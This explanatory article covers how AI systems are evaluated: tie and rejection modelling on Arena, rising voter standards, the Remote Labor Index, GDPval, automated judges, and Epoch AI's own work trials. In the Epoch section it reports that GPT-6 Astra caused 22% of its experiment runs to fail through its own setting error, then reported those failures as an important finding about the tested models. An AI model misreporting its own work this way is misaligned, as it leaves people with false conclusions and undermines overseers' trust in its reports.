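When $\lambda$ is 1, ties never happen and the formula is Bradley and Terry's. When $\lambda$ is 2, two equally strong models each win a third of the time and tie the other third. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that a single $\lambda$ for all models predicted wins reasonably well but ties less accurately. A version that let the tendency to tie vary between models closely matched both. Bakshi and colleagues also found that their correction for related models improved predictions of new votes mostly because it modelled ties. Neither change helps with rejections unless the analyst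 separates them from ordinary ties.

### An imaginary bad model as the zero point

A user in ehalit's thread proposed counting each rejection as a loss for both models against a "hypothetical perfect AI", which would get a rating of its own. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, developed a related idea with an imaginary bad model instead. Several of them also worked on Arena. Their formula gives the bad model a strength of 1 and lets it compete in every battle:

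$$P(A \text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\lambda\pi_B+1},\qquad P(\text{both bad})=\frac{1}{1+\pi_A+\pi_B}$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. Adding the same number of points to every real model's rating now changes the predictions, because stronger models should get fewer rejections. The votes can therefore determine the ratings' zero point, which ordinary comparisons cannot determine.

In the example with 800 rejections and no ties, the formula fits exactly if A has a strength of 0.15, B has a strength of 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 1. The predicted share of rejections is 1/1.25, or 80%, and A's predicted share of wins is 0.15/1.25, or 12%. If 790 of those visitors had voted "tie" and only 10 had rejected both answers, the strengths would be about 55 and 44, with $\lambda$ at about 9. (With no rejections at all, the strengths would have no upper limit.)

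| Votes | A, compared with the bad model | B, compared with the bad model |
|---|---|---|
| 120 for A, 80 for B, 800 rejections | 330 Elo points below | 400 points below |
| 120 for A, 80 for B, 790 ties, 10 rejections | 696 points above | 657 points above |

Frick and colleagues convert each strength into a percentage, $\pi/(1+\pi)$, which they interpret roughly as how often a model's answer meets the voter's minimum standard. In the first row of the table, A gets 13% and B gets 9%. In the second, both get 98%.

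Frick and colleagues trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict the strengths separately for each question. By this measure, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini and its reasoning model o1 were about equally reliable at writing suspenseful horror stories, but not equally reliable at arithmetic. They also used the predictions to send each question to whichever of 34 models should do best on it. This system entered Arena as a single model in January 2025 and scored 25 points above the best of the 34. So the formula is useful for predicting votes, but this result doesn't test whether the percentages are accurate.

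*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) applies a similar idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training or help choose among several answers. It adds an option to reject every answer and sets that option's reward at zero, so an answer with a positive reward counts as acceptable. The standard for acceptability can differ between prompts, because people tolerate more faults in some tasks than in others.

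In both methods, zero is the point at which people stop accepting answers. If people become more demanding, an unchanged model's score falls.

### Harsher verdicts on models that had not changed

Chen and colleagues examined whether that happened on Arena. They describe each vote with a *threshold model*. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities $q_A$ and $q_B$, and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold $r$. The voter rejects both when

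$$\max(q_A,q_B)<r$$

and otherwise prefers the better one. Suppose a visitor thinks one note to the drummer deserves 6 out of 10 and another deserves 5. With a threshold of 5.5, the first note wins. With a threshold of 6.5, the visitor clicks "both are bad", although the visitor still thinks the first note is better.

Voters may reject both answers from the same two models more often because they raise their threshold or because they read more closely and notice more faults. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in either case. Rejections could also rise because the answers get worse, for instance when people ask harder questions or the company running a model changes its settings.

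To rule out changes in the models, Chen and colleagues used only versions that were supposed to stay the same. These were dated releases such as gpt-4-0314 and models whose weights anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They estimated how verdicts on each pair changed from month to month.

The share of votes rejecting both answers averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024. For these pairs combined, it went from 15.5% to 23.3%, with about five months between the early and late votes.

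The additional rejections replaced decisive votes, which fell by 1.62 points a month, while ties stayed level. Among the remaining decisive votes, the stronger model's share averaged 66.5% in 2024, with an estimated trend of 0.00 points a month. A change of up to about two points in either direction over the seven and a half months of 2024 in the data could have gone undetected because of random variation. Rejections rose by about 14 points in the same period.

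The threshold model doesn't guarantee this stability. Suppose a model wins 70% of decisive votes on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. If a higher threshold turns many of the votes on hard questions into rejections, the model's overall share of decisive votes rises, even though nobody's preferences have changed. So the share stayed flat on Arena in 2024, but it could change on another site.

The stronger model's share was also less stable at first. It fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level during the first few months, when few people voted and the site had only a few early models. From December 2023 it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Since 92% of the votes came in 2024, the evidence that comparisons were stable is much better for that year than for 2023.

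### Prompts, settings and voters

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways. Rejections rose in all of them, and the rise was statistically significant in all but one. The table gives some of the results.

| Votes or comparison | Rise in rejections per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, difficulty, type and length | 1.57 |
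| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |
| Voters' first recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder questions are the most obvious alternative explanation for the trend. The public data contain no prompts or answers, so Chen and colleagues relied on LMSYS's labels for each prompt, such as its language and whether it required problem-solving. They calculate that unmeasured differences between prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to explain the whole trend. That figure depends on the maximum share of the variation in votes that prompts could explain. If that share were 10%, the figure would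 fall to 2.7. Votes on frequently repeated prompts would make a better test, but there were too few for a clear result.

A company can also change a model's hidden instructions or its limit on answer length without changing the version. Such changes would often affect how much the model writes, so Chen and colleagues looked separately at models whose answers stayed about the same length. They found a smaller but still clear rise.

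Arena's voting page changed 56 times during the period, and 11 of the changes were large. Rejections rose or fell by an average of 1.6 points on the dates of those 11 changes, and by the same average on 36 comparison dates that Chen and colleagues chose away from any large change.

The last three rows of the table are about the voters. Individual voters became harsher over time, which would not be expected if the site had only attracted more critical people. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had formed their standards elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make visitors harsher in the next, so the change seems to have built up slowly.

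However, Chen and colleagues could identify voters only by network address, and a whole office can share an address while one person can use several. Their comparison of votes by the same voter on the same pair also rests on only 11,642 votes. Regular visitors might also ask harder questions with practice. Pickier voters are still the most likely explanation for much of the rise, but how much can't be determined without the prompts and answers.

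The data also cannot show whether voters raised their thresholds or read more carefully. This matters to developers because closer reading finds existing faults, while a higher threshold means people now want more from the same answer. An experiment could separate the two by giving people answers with known faults and recording which faults they notice.

The models on Arena improved a great deal in the same period. By Chen and colleagues' ratings, an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so the rejection rate alone would not have shown any improvement.

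### Correcting the drift with unchanged models

If visitors' standards rise equally for every model, an analyst can measure the rise on some models and subtract it from the results of others. Suppose visitors reject both answers in 15% of a model's battles in January and 25% in July. If the rejection rate for other, unchanged pairs rises by 9 points over the same months, the corrected figure for July is 16%. The unchanged pairs serve as anchors even if nobody knows how good they are, because the correction uses only the change in their results.

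Chen and colleagues tried this correction on 18 unchanged models that each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the model's own results. Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the 18. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

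The method works whatever the shared cause is. If visitors had asked harder questions of every model, the correction would have removed that effect too, so its success doesn't show that the voters became pickier. It also doesn't show which month had the right standard. A company needs the corrected figure to judge whether its model got worse, and the uncorrected one to judge whether customers are satisfied today. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both.

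Rising standards can also affect the ratings when a rejection counts as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two-thirds of decisive votes, but decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total because more people reject both answers. The stronger model's lead shrinks from 83 Elo points to 66, although voters' preferences between the two models have not changed. Leaving rejections out of the rating and reporting them separately would avoid this.

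An unchanged model can also link relative ratings from different periods, as Mixtral does on Arena. In the *RSI Arena* experiment, ten AI agents each trained a language model, received visitors' votes on it, and then trained it further. Huang and colleagues included the same NVIDIA model in both rounds of voting. After they corrected for length and formatting, eight of the ten models moved up relative to it, and the median change for all ten was 28 points. In the first round, 129 of the 1,291 valid votes were "both are bad", which counts as half a win for each model. If that share had grown a lot in the second round, the gaps to the NVIDIA model would have narrowed even if the ten models hadn't improved. The rounds were only days apart, so rising standards are unlikely to have had much effect here, but they could over a year.

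Chen and colleagues' data end in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1 and other companies followed with their own reasoning models. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), a talk by Peter Gostev of Arena, gives later figures for battles between the top 25 models. Visitors rejected both answers in about 17% to 20% of these battles before reasoning models came out, about 12% after o1, and about 9% in the latest period. On software questions from experts, the figure fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

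If voters' standards kept rising after 2024, the models improved by more than these figures suggest. But Gostev warns that visitors' prompts and expectations have both changed, and he does not use unchanged models to correct his figures for this. The figures are more useful as a record of how often people were dissatisfied at the time than as a measure of how much the models improved.

A rejection rate also depends on which models are paired. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers 30% of the time. If its failures are independent of its opponent's, visitors will reject both answers in 3% of its battles against a model that fails 10% of the time, and in 15% of its battles against one that fails half the time. Restricting the count to the top 25 models keeps pairs of very weak models from dominating it, but the 9% figure still isn't any single model's failure rate. When one answer is good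 and the other is terrible, the visitor votes for the good one, and the site doesn't record that the other was unacceptable.

Some sites leave out the fourth button. In the forum thread *Add "both bad" option*, opened by the user ChuckMcSneed, people asked for the button on Judge Arena, a site that compares AI judges. A team member at Atla, the company behind the site, replied that A, B and "tie" already cover every outcome, and that "both bad" would lead to requests for "both good" and "both mediocre". Another user pointed out that two judges might both give 4 or 5 out of 5 to a text that deserves a 2, and voters would have no way to report the error.

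Atla is right that "both are bad" doesn't belong on the same list as A, B and "tie", because it answers a different question. Chen and colleagues suggest asking the two questions separately, so that a visitor always chooses the better answer and then says whether each one is acceptable. This takes a little longer, but it records the preference between two bad answers, which Arena does not record now, and gives each model its own acceptance rate. Those rates would drift as people's standards changed, so Arena would also need to show some of the same saved prompts and answers every month.

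## Freelance and office work compared with a professional's

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index (RLI) decide which of two AI systems did a job better and whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI launched the index in October 2025. Its standard for acceptable work is what a human professional delivered for the same job.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an index of 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, any files the job requires and the professional's finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours and charging an average of $633 per project, although the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

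Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work, so a real client had usually already paid for the result. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that need a team or conversations with the client, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out content writing, because AI systems could already do many of those projects. Because of these exclusions, a system's score doesn't measure the share of all freelance work it could do.

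### Two judgments of the same work

To judge an AI system against the professional, an evaluator reads the brief, studies the professional's deliverable and gives the AI's deliverable one of three verdicts:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the professional's or is significantly worse, so a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
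3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better overall than the professional's.

The share of projects with a verdict of 2 or 3 is the system's *automation rate*. It is close to an absolute measure, with the professional's work serving as an example of what is acceptable. But the scale has no obvious place for an advertisement that is slightly worse than the professional's but still good enough to use. Evaluators have to decide whether the comparison or the client's likely reaction matters more, and their instructions emphasize the client's reaction.

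Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics for each project and found them insufficient. A deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. A rubric for the tree-care advertisement might require a running time of about a minute, bold lettering and pictures that match the voiceover. An animation could meet all these requirements and still look as if a child had drawn it. An evaluator who judges the work as a whole can reject it within a minute or two, without working through a list.

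Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, and a majority of three decided each verdict. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, which is unimpressive when nearly everything fails, because two evaluators who each rejected 97% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every deliverable that evaluators had accepted, and two of them rejudged a sample of 50 projects and found no wrongly rejected work. But a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, which is more than twice the best system's automation rate at launch.

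To compare AI systems, evaluators look at two AI deliverables, with the professional's as a reference. They judge which of the two is closer to something a client would accept and which has higher overall quality. The first judgment decides the winner unless both deliverables succeed, in which case quality decides. An amateurish but complete animation can therefore beat one that stops after eight seconds, even though a client would reject both.

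These choices are harder to agree on. Evaluators gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the two systems and a tie. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so in most disagreements one evaluator chose a winner and another chose a tie.

The researchers then fit a Bradley–Terry model to both sets of verdicts together, with the professional as one more competitor, and shift the ratings so that the professional has exactly 1,000 points. That number is arbitrary, as is Mixtral's 1114 on Arena. The ratings still give some indication of whether an AI system's work is acceptable, because evaluators compared the systems with the professional and clients accepted the professional's work. The professional's deliverable is an anchor, like the scripts of known grade that exam boards include in their comparisons.

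### Clear differences between systems that nearly always failed

The table shows the results at launch. The third column converts each rating into a predicted win rate against the professional.

| System | Elo rating | Predicted wins | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 1,000 | – | – |
| Manus | 509 | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 4.1% | 1.3% |
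| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 436 | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 3.3% | 0.8% |

Manus, the highest-rated AI system, completed only six of the 240 projects acceptably (2.5%). The differences between the AI systems' ratings don't show this, and on their own would suggest steady progress and a clear leader. The ratings imply that Manus would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64% of comparisons, and Mazeika and colleagues found that newer models generally rated higher than older ones.

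The professionals had also charged less than average for those six projects, about $287 each. The total of $1,720 was about 1.2% of the value of the whole set. When the researchers sorted the evaluators' reasons for about 400 verdicts, they found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, incomplete work in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. A system that stopped producing corrupted files could gain many Elo points without completing any more projects.

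Small differences in the ratings mean little, because evaluators compared a typical pair of systems on only 25 projects. The automation rates are no better at separating the systems. ChatGPT agent has a higher rating than Sonnet 4.5 but a lower automation rate, and it had only two fewer successes, three to Sonnet 4.5's five.

### Why the predicted win rate is not the automation rate

Manus is 491 points below the professional, so the Elo formula predicts that it wins

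$$\frac{1}{1+10^{491/400}}\approx 5.6\%$$

of their comparisons. That is more than twice its automation rate.

The automation rate and the predicted win rate could differ even if the Bradley–Terry model were perfect. The automation rate counts work as good as the professional's as a full success, while a Bradley–Terry fit normally counts a tie as half a win. A system that equalled the professional on every project would have an automation rate of 100% and a predicted win rate of 50%. But ties can't explain the gap for Manus, because they make the predicted win rate lower than the automation rate, and Manus's predicted win rate is higher.

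A single rating also has to fit all of a system's results. Manus's rating covers its comparisons with Gemini, where both usually fail and evaluators look for the lesser failure, as well as its comparisons with work that a client bought. A system's odds against other AI systems may not predict its odds against the professional. If ties count as full wins, six successes for Manus and two for Gemini imply a gap of about 200 points, but their ratings are only 98 points apart. Some of that mismatch could be chance, because there were so few successes.

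Neither reason explains why all six systems are rated too high. Subtracting the same number of points from every AI system's rating would bring the predictions against the professional closer to the measured rates and leave the predictions for AI against AI unchanged. A plain maximum-likelihood fit would therefore have rated the AI systems lower. Based only on its record against the professional, Manus would be rated between 241 and 364 points, depending on how many of its six successes were ties. Perhaps the calculation included a term that pulls ratings together, which analysts often add when one competitor almost never loses.

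The automation rate measures how often a client would accept the work. The Elo rating is more useful for detecting improvement among systems that nearly always fail.

### The July 2026 results

The best automation rate rose about sixfold in the following nine months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The previous leader, Opus 4.6, had reached 4.2%.

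Some reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's result as 16.1%. The post itself originally gave that figure, as a passage quoted in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could judge only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Thirty-five successes out of 218 would give 16.1%. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

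The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators probably judged the missing projects and accepted three more. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also listed 15.80% by late July. The increase from the earlier figure hardly matters, because a sample of 240 projects has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points either way.

The professional's work provides a fixed reference for comparing the two rounds, which Arena's votes could not. A client's brief and the freelancer's files are the same in July 2026 as in October 2025. If every AI system had improved equally, their automation rates would have risen, even though the gaps between them would have stayed the same.

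The test conditions changed, however. At launch, generating a deliverable cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed each system up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a default budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It also added a second AI agent that criticized the work as a demanding client would, so the first could revise it. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better models, better tools and more computing. This is a reasonable way to measure what AI systems can do, but not how much the models alone improved.

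Fable 5 still failed on more than four in five projects. In the ring project, its design was much better than earlier systems' designs, but its rounded prongs looked unprofessional up close. According to the post, none of its three examples of Fable 5's work would pass as finished.

### An automated judge that got the order right

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge. It opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted a single threshold until the judge's overall success rate for four earlier models roughly matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. Then they used the judge on two models that had not been used to set the threshold.

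| Models judged | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. It correctly put both new models well above the old ones, so it would have been a good guide for choosing a model. But a company that used the judge to decide whether to replace its freelancers would have expected more than twice as many usable results as it got.

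The judge's verdicts also gave the wrong gaps between the models. Opus 4.8 succeeded about two and a half times as often as the earlier models according to the human verdicts, but about six times as often according to the judge's. The rank correlation doesn't reflect this error because it uses only the models' order, and it covers only a handful of models.

Measuring agreement project by project might not have revealed the problem either. To raise Opus 4.8's success rate from 8.3% to 18.8%, the judge had to give the wrong verdict on at least 10.5% of projects. Because successes were rare, it could have agreed with the human evaluators on almost 90% of projects and still more than doubled the rate, if all its errors favored the model.

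GPT-5.5's work on an apartment redesign shows how an AI judge can go wrong. The client wanted a 3D model of the bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered a misshapen, untextured model and an attractive picture from an image generator. To notice that the picture was not made from the model, a judge has to open the model in the right software and inspect it. AI systems are still poor at operating such software, so the judge shared the weaknesses of the systems it was judging.

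This probably also explains why a threshold that worked for earlier models failed for newer ones. Mazeika and colleagues noted at launch that AI deliverables often had glaring errors. As those errors disappear, more of the remaining faults are ones that only a careful user of the software would find. The researchers could reset the threshold for each new generation of models, but only with human verdicts on those models.

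### GDPval: a blind comparison

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, which Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues introduced in 2025, also uses professionals' work as the baseline. Experts compare an AI system's output with a professional's without knowing which is which, and their choices determine the system's win rate. A system that wins half of its comparisons is level with the professionals.

Mazeika and colleagues report that AI models were near parity with professionals on GDPval when the best system on their Remote Labor Index (RLI) was completing 2.5% of projects. Manus had a rating of 509 on an Elo scale that sets the professional at 1,000. These results are compatible because the two benchmarks cover different work. GDPval covers kinds of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. The RLI projects took professionals more than twice as long on average,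 and many of them involved video, 3D models or architectural drawings.

The phrase "as good as a professional" means little until someone specifies which professional and which job. A professional's work, used as an anchor, sets the zero point only for work of the same kind. A system could match a consultant at writing a memo and be far worse than an animator at animation, and a single figure for "human level" would not show either result.

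The two benchmarks also differ in what the evaluators know. The RLI labels the professional's work "reference" and the AI's work "alternative", and its training materials warn evaluators about common faults in AI work, such as unreadable text in pictures. Evaluators who know what to look for will find more real faults, but they may also be harsher on the AI than on a freelancer who made the same mistake. Hiding the labels removes that bias, although experts may still recognize an AI system's style.

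One drawback of blind comparison is that the evaluator can't use the professional's deliverable as a guide to what the client wanted, because neither deliverable is labeled. The evaluator has to judge from the brief and from experience.

OpenAI also tried an automated grader. According to the Center for AI Safety, it agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI called it "not a full substitute for industry expert graders". The extra errors could raise the AI's win rate by about five points if they all favoured the AI, but a system near parity would keep roughly the same win rate if they favoured the AI and the professional equally. The results for the RLI judge suggest rechecking the direction of the errors for each new model.

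### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

The research organization Epoch AI can use a different standard, which is what it expects of its own employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It scored the results with the rubrics it would apply to an employee's work.

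The two top-scoring systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls a 65% score "still a failed task". A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the AI system. No task in the round reached that score, so an employee would have had to revise or reject the work.

The percentage of items met doesn't show how hard it would be for the models to reach 100%, because they may have met the easy items first. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the tested models too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the tested models could do. A mistake like that can make the whole experiment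 useless, however many other items the report satisfies.

Mazeika and colleagues avoided rubrics because of this difficulty. It affects Epoch's version less because the company treats any score below 100% as a failure instead of giving partial credit. But a chart could still meet every item and look wrong to an experienced designer. After seeing many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 designed a chart in that style with so much information that it no longer communicated well, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one.

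Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's own ranking of general ability. Epoch could therefore identify the best available models and also conclude that none of them was good enough for its work.

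As with the RLI's missing writing projects, the choice of tasks affects the score. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the organization now partly automates that step. If researchers keep dropping tasks that AI systems can do, the average score can stay low while more work is automated. A low average on the remaining tasks helps show what AI systems still can't do, but it is a poor measure of how much of an employee's week they could take over.

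### Weak points of a human anchor

The RLI leaderboard combines work by many people, who charged anything from a few dollars to $22,500, into one professional competitor with 1,000 points. Suppose one freelancer rushed a logo for an undemanding client, and another spent weeks perfecting an animation. An AI system would need much less skill to match the logo, so its automation rate depends partly on how good each freelancer was.

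Evaluators are instructed to excuse small flaws or unimportant omissions in the AI's work if the professional's work has the same ones. This is fair because the client accepted those faults from the freelancer, but it makes the freelancer's lapses part of the standard. Comparing the AI's work with several freelancers' work on the same brief would show how much the verdict depends on which freelancer did the work.

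The comparison also favors the professional, who never fails because Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects in which the human deliverable succeeded. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes misread it, miss something or do poor work. If evaluators accepted, say, 80% of second freelancers' deliverables, it would be fairer to compare Fable 5's 15.8% with 80% than with 100%. The gap would still be very large today, but the choice of baseline will matter much more when an AI system reaches 75%.

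Comparison with a professional's work can't reveal a flaw that both deliverables share. If the freelancer and the AI system both draw a floor plan in which the bathroom door hits the washbasin, an evaluator who uses the freelancer's plan as the guide may judge them equally good. The brief helps prevent this only for requirements that the client thought to mention. Evaluators also have to judge each project on the spot, so even if the AI system's tree-care advertisement matches the professional's, nobody finds out whether it brings in customers.

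The standard can shift over time even when the deliverable is fixed. Arena's visitors became harsher towards unchanged pairs of models, and evaluators' idea of a "reasonable client" could shift in the same way. If people come to expect more polished work because AI systems have made it easy to produce, an evaluator in 2027 might reject an animation that would have passed in 2025. The organizers could test for this by mixing some of the 2025 deliverables into later rounds without telling the evaluators. Outsiders can check little, since 230 of the 240 projects are private to keep them out of models' training data. The *Remote Labor Index* page in Epoch AI's directory of benchmarks carries the label "Not enough info".

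The anchor will also become less informative once AI systems overtake it. Suppose one system matches or beats the professional on 228 of the 240 projects (an automation rate of 95%) and another does so on 234 (97.5%). If each success counts as a win, their Elo ratings from these results alone would be about 1,512 and 1,636, a gap of 124 points from six projects. The same problem arose at the bottom of the scale, where four projects separated Manus and Gemini.

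Direct comparisons between the two strong systems would measure their difference more precisely. But if both nearly always beat an ordinary freelancer's animation, evaluators can't tell from those wins whether either system's work is as good as a leading studio's. They would need to add the studio's work to the comparisons.
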